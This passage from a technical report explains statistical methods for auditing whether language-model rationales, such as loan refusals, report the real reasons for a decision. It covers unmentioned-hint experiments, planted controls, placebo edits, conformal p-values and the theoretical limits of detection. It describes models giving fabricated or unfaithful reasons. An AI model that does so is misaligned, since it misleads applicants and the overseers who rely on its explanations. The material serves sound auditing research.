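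Both methods have successors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, detectors that need less compute because they estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activations instead of repeated sampling. The *SelfCheck-Eval* framework includes a module that looks for words that are rare in the model's other answers to the same question. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by checking whether each of 25 other answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. An auditor could apply this version to each statement in a rationale.

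All these methods were designed to find unreliable claims, not unfaithful reasons. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean answers that are wrong and change arbitrarily from run to run, rather than invented reasons, and their method doesn't test what produced an answer. If a model guesses a different date each time and bases its answer on the guess, its rationale is unstable but faithful. A model that always cites debt but decides by postcode gives a fabricated rationale that stays the same across runs.

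False claims can be stable across repeated answers. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further answers supported the original claim in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

### Stated confidence and agreement

If a model reports its confidence accurately, the figure should usually be lower when its answer keeps changing. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured this relationship in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They calculated two scores for each question:

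agreement = runs with the most common answer / all runs

confidence = average stated confidence in the runs with that answer

Suppose an auditor runs each of 200 loan applications through a model 20 times, asking for a decision, the reasons and a confidence from 0 to 100. One application gets 14 refusals and 6 approvals, so its agreement score is 0.70. The refusals have an average stated confidence of 88, so its confidence score is 0.88. The auditor scores the other 199 applications the same way and finds a rank correlation of only 0.06 between the two scores, which means they put the applications in almost unrelated orders.

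A permutation test shows how often chance would produce a correlation this high:

1. Leave the 200 agreement scores in place and shuffle the 200 confidence scores among the applications.
2. Calculate the rank correlation again.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose correlation is at least as high as the real one, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(10,000 + 1).

Angdembay and colleagues used this formula to test their detectors of internal activations. With 200 cases, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√199, or 0.071. About 1,990 of the 10,000 shuffles would reach 0.06, which gives a p-value of 0.20. If the real correlation were 0.40, almost certainly none would reach it, and the p-value would be 0.0001, the lowest this test can give.

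The auditor has to shuffle whole applications rather than single runs, because treating the 4,000 runs as independent would reduce the standard deviation to 0.016 and make a correlation of 0.06 look highly significant. If the batch mixes easy mortgages with difficult business loans, the auditor should also shuffle only within each type, because a difference between the types could create a correlation even if confidence meant nothing within either type. An auditor who tries several measures and keeps the best must repeat that selection in every shuffle, as Angdembay and colleagues did when they chose the best layer of a network.

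A p-value of 0.20 doesn't show that confidence and agreement are unrelated. With 200 cases, a measured correlation of 0.06 is consistent with a true correlation between about −0.08 and 0.20. If the true correlation were 0.12, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time.

The true correlation may also be low for reasons other than fabrication. If the model gives the same decision in all 20 runs for 180 of the 200 applications, agreement hardly varies, which leaves little for confidence to correlate with. Confidence may also barely vary. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared the stated confidence of six models with whether their answers were correct. The correlation was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's stated confidence was almost constant, so it could not have correlated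 strongly with anything.

A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than agreement. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, in four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt's wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that changing to an equivalent prompt moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

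Stated confidence and agreement between samples can both be informative even when they are weakly correlated, so a low correlation is not proof of fabrication. The best evidence for this comes from Del and colleagues, who found that the correlation was low with few samples, rose as they added more, and was lower in mathematics than in other subjects. Yet with eight samples, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.78 in the sciences and 0.73 in the humanities. Confidence and agreement contained different information, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

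*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on questions with ten options and found that all of them overstated their confidence. Gemma-3-4B was right only 16% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 78 percentage points. But even a convincing failure on this test would show only that the confidence figure is unreliable, because a model could attach a meaningless "95% confident" to an accurate account of its reasons. A model that reports its confidence well could also still invent its reasons.

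### One-sided evidence

Investigators grew suspicious of Stapel partly because his effects were too strong. A rationale can be too strong in a similar way if every fact in it supports the answer even though the decision is close. If a model approves an application in 11 of 20 runs and refuses it in 9, there are probably good points on both sides.

An auditor could compare the share of rationales that include no evidence against their answer in close cases and in clear ones. If the rationales reflect how the model weighed the evidence, they should include opposing evidence more often in close cases. The auditor can estimate how large a difference chance would produce by randomly shuffling the "close" and "clear" labels among the cases. If the real difference is no larger, the rationales may be arguments for a decision rather than accounts of how the model made it.

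Close cases are a sensible place to look for one-sided rationales, because *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. But rationales can also be one-sided for ordinary reasons. A refusal letter usually gives only the reasons for refusing, and a prompt that asks a model to justify its decision encourages the same kind of answer. Shen and colleagues' annotators treated one-sided explanations as a sign of unfaithfulness in single chains, but comparing one-sidedness across a batch is only a proposal.

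A sharper test is to compare how the model describes one fact when it reaches different decisions. Suppose the model refuses an application 10 times and approves it 10 times. It calls the applicant's debts heavy in nine of the refusals but only two of the approvals. If the auditor shuffled the decisions among the 20 rationales, at least nine of the 11 "heavy" descriptions would be paired with refusals only about once in 365 shuffles. The description therefore depends on the decision, or the decision depends on the description.

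The test can't show whether the model decided to refuse and then called the debts heavy, or judged the debts heavy and refused for that reason, in which case its rationale would be faithful. The same ambiguity applies to the shifting film dates that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

### Recycled wording

If a model writes the same explanation for very different applicants, the explanation may have little to do with any of them. *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026) measured this kind of repetition in models' explanations of financial events. After removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, it calculated

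reuse = 1 − distinct explanations / all explanations

A set of 5,000 loan refusals with 1,250 distinct explanations would have a reuse rate of 0.75. Llama models had the highest reuse rates in the study. The study also used Self-BLEU, which measures shared short phrases and can detect repetition when the texts aren't identical. Neither measure is a test of whether the explanations were faithful.

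A high rate of repetition means little without a comparison, because models repeat themselves more than people do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The model answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the human answers, but they were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. An auditor who compared model rationales with human explanations would probably find nearly any model suspicious.

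The auditor can make a better comparison within the batch by grouping applicants by their circumstances, such as heavy debts or a short work history, and measuring how similar the rationales are within and between groups. The auditor then shuffles the rationales among the applicants and measures again. If the real rationales are no more alike within groups than the shuffled ones, their wording doesn't reflect the circumstances used to form the groups. The model may still have used other facts, so the auditor has to choose the groups carefully.

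Rationales that reuse the same wording can also be faithful. If a lender's model refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income and always gives that as the reason, the rationales will be nearly identical and true. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the same sentence also appears in refusals of applicants with small debts.

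## Setting alarm thresholds without labelled rationales

Each of these tests gives a score or a count, and the auditor must decide how extreme a result has to be to raise an alarm. Suppose a lender's model has written 10,000 rationales, 500 of them fabricated. A test with a sensitivity of 23% catches 115 of the fabricated ones. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 faithful rationales, and 55% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 8%, it flags 760 faithful rationales, and only 13% of its flags are correct.

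In the anchoring experiment, the best variance test caught 9 of 39 fabricated data sets (23%) and flagged none of the 36 genuine ones, which is compatible with both false-positive rates. A test that wrongly flags 8% of genuine cases would still flag none of 36 about 5% of the time (0.92³⁶). The test's sensitivity is also uncertain, with plausible values from about 13% to 38%.

This table shows the effect of the base rate, with the sensitivity still at 23%.

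| Fabricated, of 10,000 | Caught | False flags at 1% | Flags correct | False flags at 8% | Flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 99 | 19% | 792 | 3% |
| 500 | 115 | 95 | 55% | 760 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 460 | 80 | 85% | 640 | 42% |

An auditor doesn't know which row applies, but can estimate the base rate from the share of rationales that the test flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

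If the test flags 210 of the 10,000 and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated base rate is (0.021 − 0.01)/(0.23 − 0.01), or 5%. If the false-positive rate is 2%, the same 210 flags imply a base rate of about 0.5%. At 2.1%, all 210 could be false alarms. The auditor therefore can't reliably estimate the base rate from the number of flags without measuring the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. As with faulty question pairs, the auditor needs 299 faithful cases with no false alarms, or 473 with one, to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

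The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer needs two hours per flagged rationale, finding 115 fabrications takes 420 hours using the test with the 1% rate and 1,750 hours using the one with the 8% rate.

### Reference samples

The most direct way to set a threshold is to score a reference sample of rationales believed to be faithful and see how many of them score as high as the suspect one. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the formula for what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

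p = (1 + reference items that score at least as high)/(1 + all reference items)

Suppose the auditor has 199 reference rationales, and three of them score at least as high as the suspect one. The p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. If the suspect rationale is faithful and comes from the same distribution as the reference sample, its p-value will be 0.02 or lower no more than 2% of the time. This holds for any score, so a bad score won't raise the false-positive rate, though it will miss fabrications. The fabricated rationales don't have to resemble one another, because *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows each outlier to come from a different distribution.

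The lowest possible p-value with n reference items is 1/(n + 1). With 36 items, it is 1/37, or about 0.027, so an auditor could not flag anything at a threshold of 1%.

The guarantee holds only if the reference rationales are of the same kind as the faithful ones under test. If the reference rationales are for simple mortgages and the suspect ones are for complicated business loans, faithful rationales for the business loans may score higher just because the cases are harder. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink and colleagues recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic, and the same advice applies here. The reference rationales must also be independent of one another, so 20 rationales for one application don't count as 20 items. The auditor can't use the same rationales both to develop the score and to calibrate it.

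The reference sample may also contain unnoticed fabrications. This usually makes the test too cautious, as Bashari and colleagues found on nine data sets. Suppose ten of the 199 reference rationales are fabricated and have the ten highest scores. At a threshold of 0.02, the test can flag a new rationale only if that rationale outscores at least seven of those ten. The test therefore raises fewer false alarms but misses many fabrications.

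This reasoning assumes that fabricated items usually score higher than genuine ones. If they score lower, hidden fabrications in the reference sample can raise the false-positive rate instead. Step removal carries this risk because it gave higher faithfulness scores to unfaithful chains of thought than to faithful ones.

Deleting the most suspicious items from the reference sample can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose all 199 reference rationales are faithful, but the auditor deletes the ten with the highest scores as a precaution. A new faithful rationale now gets a p-value of 0.02 or lower if its score is among the top 13 when ranked with the original 199, so the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 6.5%. Bashari and colleagues suggest spending a small budget, such as 50 labels, on the highest-scoring reference items and deleting only those that turn out to be outliers. An auditor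 could investigate those 50 rationales by changing the facts they cite. This test has to differ from the one being calibrated, or the auditor will again be deleting rationales because of their scores.

### Planted controls

An auditor who has no rationales known to be faithful can build some and use them to measure the check's false-positive rate. The auditor also needs rationales known to be fabricated to measure its sensitivity.

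One way to produce explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful is to alter the facts a model relies on, as Zaman and Srivastava did. In one of their tasks, a model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The normal answer is two. If the model uses altered facts, in which a countertop is a fruit and a grape is a piece of furniture, the answer is still two, but for a different reason. An explanation that counts the grape is then unfaithful, and one that counts the countertop is faithful. In their main experiments, they put the altered facts in the prompt, which an auditor can do without access to the model's weights.

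An auditor of the lender's model could invent a rule in the same way, such as refusing applications whose reference number ends in 7. The auditor would keep only cases where changing that digit changes the decision. A rationale that cites the rule is then a faithful control, and one that cites the applicant's debts instead is a fabricated control.

The measured sensitivity depends on which fabrications the auditor plants. In *C2-Faith*, the judges' accuracy on altered steps ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the type of edit. *C2-Faith* used only solutions with at least five steps and left the beginning and end unchanged, so that a judge couldn't succeed by reading only the first or last step. If an auditor's planted flaws are all obvious, the test will seem more sensitive than it is.

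A more serious question is whether planted fabrications resemble those that models produce unprompted. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with two kinds of constructed rationale. For the instructed kind, they gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write convincing steps leading to that answer. The other came from their hint experiment, in which a model switched from a wrong answer to the hinted one without mentioning the hint. They trained small detectors on the model's internal activations to separate each kind from genuine solutions, then applied the detectors to the chains of thought that human experts had labelled.

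The instructed rationales were easy to tell from genuine ones, with better-than-chance results in all seven models tested. But a detector trained on them was useless on the expert-labelled chains. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over all layers.

| Detector trained on | Tested on labelled chains with | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationales | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed rationales | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
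| Hinted mathematics answers | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hinted mathematics answers | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 result was clearly better than chance. When the researchers used hinted answers to logic questions, the pattern reversed, and the detector carried over weakly for Qwen (0.553) but not for Llama. They had not planned the logic comparison as a main test, so it is weaker evidence. The match with wrong answers was also unexpected, since all the hinted chains ended in right answers. Nobody has identified what the two groups have in common.

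These results come from detectors that few outsiders could build, 0.616 is a weak signal, and the expert labels may be wrong about some chains. But the results are a good reason not to use instructed rationalisations as the only fabricated controls, because a test might catch nearly all of them and still miss the fabrications that matter. Chen and colleagues used controls of this kind, forced defences, to check their counterfactual method, so the large drop they found is weak evidence of how the method handles ordinary fabrications.

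It is better to use controls in which something, such as an unmentioned hint, really changed the model's answer. The useful source of hints differed between Llama and Qwen, so an auditor should use several kinds of hint and several subjects, and report the sensitivity for each separately. Because of sampling noise, the model might have reached the hinted answer in some of these controls even without the hint. Angdembay and colleagues therefore also built a stricter set, which kept a chain only if the model failed the problem in two more attempts without the hint. This left 47 of 185 chains for Llama and 20 of 70 for Qwen, so an auditor who wants 100 strict controls may need to start with about 400 chains.

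The faithful and fabricated controls should also be equally difficult. In the hint experiment they were not, because the model had solved only the faithful set without help. A detector given only the questions could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.646 for Llama, so a test that measured only difficulty would appear to detect fabrication. But difficulty probably doesn't explain the 0.616 on the labelled chains, because the question-only detector scored 0.413 on them.

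### Placebo edits

Tests that change the input need a control of their own, because models sometimes change their answers after any edit at all. That control is a placebo edit, which should make no difference, such as rewording a sentence. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

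If an auditor flags every rationale that doesn't mention gender when a gender swap changes the answer, nearly all the flags might be due to the model's general sensitivity to wording. The share of placebo edits that trigger the same rule estimates the rule's false-positive rate.

The placebo paraphrase has to change about as much text as the real edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on the question of whether a patient could be treated at home. A mismatch in length would make the real edit look less influential than it is if the paraphrase is longer, and more influential if it is shorter.

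Repeating the unchanged question is not enough, because it measures only the randomness of the model's sampling. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on three medical decisions with two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise, but 12 of those effects disappeared when they compared the edit with a paraphrase. The loan example, in which a new postcode cut refusals from 18 of 20 to 6 of 20, lacks a paraphrase control. The auditor should also reword 20 copies of the application without changing any facts, and count the refusals.

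A strict comparison might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked their method with planted controls. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. When they instead made the patient one year older and asked the same question, four of the five measures on the smaller model showed no effect, and the fifth only just crossed the usual 0.05 threshold.

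The method also found a gender bias in Qwen3-32B. Changing a person in a short biography from a man to a woman made the model less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse. The shift would lower a probability of 50% to about 38%. But the model was usually so confident that its answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. An auditor who can't see answer probabilities could easily miss an effect like this.

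A paraphrase used as a placebo may alter the meaning. In a medical case, a small change in wording can make a patient seem less reliable. The placebo then has a real effect, which makes the test too conservative. Image edits have a similar problem, because software that changes one object may disturb the rest of the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a placebo for this. The researchers instruct the image editor to keep the content the same, and they map whatever it changes anyway.

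### Permutation tests

A permutation test can show whether a real edit had more effect than its placebo. Suppose the auditor changes the postcode in 100 applications and separately paraphrases the same 100. In 14 cases only the new postcode changes the decision, and in 4 only the paraphrase does. If the two edits were equally influential, each would be equally likely to be the one that changed the decision in any of these 18 cases. Swapping the labels in every possible way shows that the postcode would then account for at least 14 of the 18 about 1.5% of the time.

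The calculation assumes that the labels are interchangeable if the postcode doesn't matter, which is only true if the placebo is a fair match. It also assumes that the cases are independent. In the data Angdembay and colleagues analysed, several models had answered each question, so they recalculated their uncertainty by resampling the 340 questions instead of the 1,303 chains. Their results barely changed.

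A permutation p-value is not always a false-positive rate. The test of stated confidence, for example, flags a batch that looks like shuffled data. In the earlier example with 200 cases, it would miss a weak but real correlation about half the time and so raise a false alarm. The auditor can only find this false-alarm rate by running the test on batches of the same size that are known to be faithful.

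### Combining several tests

Two tests that both flag a rationale are stronger evidence than one only if they make different mistakes. Two independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, will both flag a faithful rationale once in 10,000 cases, but this could happen once in 100 if they respond to the same feature. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, the number of unsupported steps in a chain correlated with its total number of steps at 0.86 to 0.89, so an auditor who counted both as warning signs would mostly be counting length twice.

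Combining tests that have little in common can improve detection. On 144 of Llama's wrong answers, the prompted judge and a detector reading internal activations had a correlation of only 0.05. The judge alone reached an AUROC of about 0.60, and averaging the two raised it to 0.70. The sample is small, however, and the true improvement could be as little as 0.02.

The rule for combining tests also affects error rates. If an auditor runs ten independent tests with a 1% false-positive rate and flags a rationale when any of them fires, the overall rate is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Requiring two tests to agree means missing more fabrications, because two independent tests that each catch 23% of fabrications will both catch only about 5%. Hartgerink and colleagues argue against widespread automatic use of forensic tests partly because fabricated data may be irregular in one respect and normal in another.

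A safer method is to combine the scores into one number, such as the average rank, and calculate that number for the reference sample too. The conformal p-value then accounts for the correlations, because the reference sample has the same correlations.

The auditor can also use the tests in stages. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes automated checks for every clinical trial and more laborious ones for those that raise concerns. Suppose the test with the 8% false-positive rate flags 875 of the lender's rationales, 115 of them correctly. The auditor then runs new queries on those 875, using an independent test that catches 60% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of faithful rationales. This leaves 69 correct flags and 38 false ones, so the share of correct flags rises from 13% to 64%.

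Testing many rationales also produces many false flags. If all 10,000 rationales in a test were faithful, a threshold of 0.01 would still flag about 100. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag at or below 5%, the auditor would need a threshold of 0.000005, and a conformal p-value can't be that low without at least 199,999 reference rationales.

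For screening, it is more practical to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

1. Sort the 10,000 p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply each one's position in the list by the acceptable share of wrong flags, say 10%, and divide by 10,000.
3. Find the last p-value that is no higher than this limit, and flag it and all those before it.

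At position 200, the limit is 200 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.002. With 499 reference rationales, 0.002 is also the lowest possible p-value, so the procedure can't use it as the cutoff unless at least 200 of the suspect rationales outscore the whole reference sample. With 9,999 reference rationales, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, and ten would be enough.

The p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same reference sample. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the false discovery rate can still be controlled exactly, but only as an average over many possible reference samples, so an auditor with one unlucky sample could do worse. The paper also presents a stricter method, which gives an upper limit on a detector's false-positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so an auditor can choose the threshold after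 looking at the reference scores.

None of these corrections accounts for tests that the auditor tried and didn't report. The best protection is a plan, written before seeing the results, that names the tests, the direction of each score, the threshold, the controls and the rules for excluding cases. Angdembay and colleagues, for example, wrote their judge's prompt before seeing any of its output. They named two comparisons in advance as the main tests of whether hinted answers resemble labelled ones, and called the other comparisons exploratory. To correct for having two main tests, they used Holm's method, which multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests, so Llama's 0.017 became 0.034.

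A plan can also commit the auditor to a bad test, as happened with the variance analysis in the anchoring experiment. Trying each test on controls before finalising the plan would expose many such mistakes.

Searching for unexpected patterns is still worthwhile, but the auditor has to confirm them on fresh cases. An auditor who tests 40 patterns at the 5% level will find about two by chance. The auditor could search 5,000 of the rationales, pick the most promising pattern, and test only that one on the other 5,000. When Angdembay and colleagues searched the layers of Llama's network for signs of unfaithfulness in right answers, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.759, but a permutation test that allowed for the search gave a p-value of 0.19. That group had only 26 unfaithful chains, so the signal may be real, but confirming it would require new data.

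### What a flag allows an auditor to say

Researchers who check clinical trials distinguish an anomaly from its cause. One team analysed 167 trials from journals on spinal medicine, found no sign of widespread fraud and told readers they could generally assume the trials were genuine. Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*. They could not reproduce 172 of 522 reported p-values, and the numbers didn't add up in 51 of 929 variables. One trial with 43 participants reported nine smokers and 38 non-smokers, a total of 47.

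Bolland and colleagues did not conclude that anyone had committed fraud. They argue that published figures can show errors or improbable patterns, but that only an investigation can tell whether the cause was an honest mistake or fabrication. They consider it just as unwise to rule fraud out. The method used on the spine trials looks for p-values close to 0 or 1, so a trial with ten p-values between 0.45 and 0.55 would pass, even though that pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance.

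For rationales, the anomaly might be that refusals cite debts but don't change when the debts shrink. The rationale could be fabricated, but there could also be a second sufficient reason for refusal, the edit could be badly designed, or the provider could have switched models between queries. Investigators would need to run further queries and, if possible, examine the developer's logs and the model's internal activations. Confirming that the rationale was fabricated would not establish intent.

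An anomaly in a batch is also weak evidence about any one rationale in it. Bolland and colleagues declined to comment on individual trials because some of their tests applied only to the whole group. If the wording of 5,000 refusals is unrelated to the applicants' circumstances, the auditor can report this for the batch but can't tell a particular applicant that the reasons in their letter were invented.

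Mo and colleagues warn that wrongly flagging a sound trial can delay useful evidence and damage reputations. They want screening systems to have documented error rates and to leave the verdict to people. An auditor's report should therefore state the anomaly, the error rates and how the auditor measured them, along with the explanations that remain open. For the lender's model, it might read:

The auditors tested 10,000 loan refusals, using a method and threshold fixed in advance. In 210 cases, the stated reasons did not match the model's decisions when the auditors changed the application. The same test flagged 10 of 1,000 comparison cases with rationales believed to be faithful. At that rate, about 100 of the 210 flags are probably false alarms, and as many as 170 could be. The test caught only 23 of 100 planted fabrications, so it probably missed many others. The auditors do not know why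 any individual rationale failed, and the results are not evidence of an intention to mislead. They recommend that the lender review the 210 decisions and that the developer provide the records needed to investigate them.

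## What no consistency test can detect

The test in the lender's audit caught only 23 of 100 planted fabrications, and a better test might catch more. But every test has a ceiling, which depends on how much fabricated outputs differ from faithful ones. Statisticians measure this difference by the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here x is one possible output, P(x) is its share among faithful outputs, and Q(x) is its share among fabricated ones. An output includes everything the auditor can see, including the rationale, the application, the decision and the model's responses to further queries. D is 0 if every output has the same share in both groups, and 1 if no output occurs in both.

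Any test flags some set of possible outputs. Its sensitivity is the total of Q(x) over that set, and its false-positive rate is the total of P(x). The gap between the two is widest if the test flags exactly those outputs that are more common among the fabricated ones, and then it equals D. So for every test

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ D

If D is 0.1, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of fabrications. If 500 of 10,000 rationales are fabricated, it would catch at most 55 and wrongly flag 95.

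Many tests can't reach this ceiling. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1% of faithful rationales and 11% of fabricated ones, which are otherwise alike. D is 0.1, and a test that flags the phrase reaches the ceiling, catching 11% of fabricated rationales with a 1% false-positive rate. Now suppose the rationales differ only in the main reason they give. Among faithful rationales, 50% cite debts, 30% income and 20% missed payments, while among fabricated ones the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. D is again 0.1, but flagging every rationale that cites debts would flag half of the faithful ones. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the auditor could flag only one in 50 of the rationales that cite debts, which would catch 1.2% of the fabricated ones.

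If D is above zero, larger batches help because small differences add up. Suppose a batch of 100 independent rationales is either entirely faithful or entirely fabricated. The stock phrase should appear about once in a faithful batch and 11 times in a fabricated one. Flagging every batch in which it appears at least five times would catch 98.9% of the fabricated batches and wrongly flag 0.3% of the faithful ones.

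Real batches usually mix genuine and fabricated rationales, which makes detection much harder. If only 5% of the rationales are fabricated, the share containing the phrase rises from 1% to 1.5%. To detect that rise with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, the auditor would need about 5,300 rationales and would have to know that the normal share is exactly 1%.

If D is zero, faithful and fabricated batches also look alike, however large they are. Careful human fabricators come close to this limit when they use a computer to generate their random variation. A model might reach it by accident. For example, a lender's model that decides by debts and one that decides by postcode could write identical refusal letters, and no analysis of the letters alone would distinguish the two models. But if the auditor can change the postcode and see the new decision, that decision is part of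 the outputs, and D may be large.

### Models that respond identically

Changing the inputs has a limit of its own. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, consider detectors that can intervene on a model's question or its written reasoning but see only how the model responds. Let R be the complete list of allowed interventions and the model's responses to them. Let F be a model whose written reasoning produces its answers, and U a model whose written reasoning plays no part in them. The theorem is that if F and U have the same R, every such detector gives them the same score. The proof takes two lines:

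1. The detector sees only R, so its score is some function g(R).
2. If R(F) = R(U), then g(R(F)) = g(R(U)), so the scores are equal and so are the verdicts at any threshold.

The proof is almost trivial, so the important question is whether such pairs of models exist. The addition example suggests they can, because a model that carried digits could give the same sum and explanation as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did not carry digits.

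If both models get all ordinary sums right, asking for a thousand more won't distinguish them. Mohammad and colleagues point out that neither a more powerful detector nor more observations from the same interventions can help. A new kind of intervention might help, such as asking for sums of very long numbers, where the two methods might make different mistakes.

If a model's answers vary from run to run, R contains probabilities instead of single answers. Two models with the same probabilities have a distance D of zero, so the theorem is a special case of the earlier ceiling. The theorem also makes precise Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that tests of outputs measure self-consistency and not faithfulness. But it applies only to the interventions on the list. The debt model and the postcode model can have the same R only if the auditor never changes the postcode independently of the debts.

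### How many cases an audit needs

Even if a difference exists, the auditor may not have enough cases to find it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study this problem for local explanations, which describe how a model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. They treat each explanation as a region of similar cases and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions there. For example, an applicant might be told that the model refuses people with debts above £20,000 and an income below £25,000.

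They define three quantities:

- The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region where the rule and the model disagree.
- The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses.
- The locality, λ, is the share of all cases that fall within the smallest region.

Suppose 400 applicants fall within the region in the example, and the model approved 60 of them. The local loss is 60/400, or 15%, so the explanation fails if γ is 10%. If 30% of applicants receive explanations that fail, the explainability loss is 0.3. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this measure over the average local loss because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

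The auditor receives n randomly drawn cases, each with the model's decision and explanation, and must estimate the explainability loss. The auditor accepts a relative error of up to ε₁ in the limit γ and an error of up to ε₂ in the estimate.

The lower bound applies to any auditing method and nearly any distribution of cases. Some model and set of explanations will always exist for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

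n ≤ c₀/(ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the number of cases. This is true even for very simple explanations, whose rule gives the same decision throughout a box-shaped region.

The upper bound comes from a method that works. The auditor splits the cases in half and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, this needs at most

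1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. Suppose γ is 0.2 and ε₁ is 0.5, so that the auditor treats local losses between 0.1 and 0.3 as borderline. The second term is then 100/λ. If the smallest region holds 1% of applicants, it comes to 10,000 cases, but if that region holds one millionth of them, it comes to 100 million.

The auditor needs to see other cases inside each region. If a region holds one millionth of the data, an audit of 10,000 random cases will include an average of 0.01 cases from it, with a 99% chance of including none. If all 10,000 explanations have regions this small, only about 100 of the regions will contain another audited case, and nearly all of those will contain just one, which isn't enough to show whether the rule fails on 2% of the region or 40%.

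The auditor could pool the 100 single cases, but this would give only an average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule out cleverer pooling by constructing models for which a few cases per region give no information about the explainability loss. But the constants in their proof are weak. With a λ of one millionth, the proof guarantees failure only up to a few hundred cases, so it doesn't show that an audit of 10,000 must fail. The relationship between λ and the number of cases needed is more informative than the exact minimum.

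Small regions are hard to avoid when each case has many features. In one of their examples, all cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere is a ball around that point and a rule that divides the ball with a flat boundary. Either the rule disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 14 features, that is about one case in 1.6 million.

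Written rationales don't fit this framework exactly, but some imply a region and a rule. "Refused because debts exceed half of income" implies that the model refuses everyone with such debts. That rule could cover thousands of applicants, and a regulator with a year of decisions could check it. A rationale that cites a seasonal job, a recent move and two missed payments in March may apply to no other applicant, so the extra detail makes it harder to check even though it also makes it more convincing.

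Other rationales don't clearly define the region where their rule applies. For example, "Debts were high in view of the whole application" gives no threshold for "high," so the auditor has to guess one. The theorem doesn't cover this added difficulty.

An auditor who can submit new queries is in a better position than the theorem assumes. An auditor sampling at random would need about 50 million cases to see 50 from a region that holds one millionth of the data. One who can submit queries can instead write 50 variations on one applicant, all inside the region, but the results are relevant only if the variations resemble real applicants.

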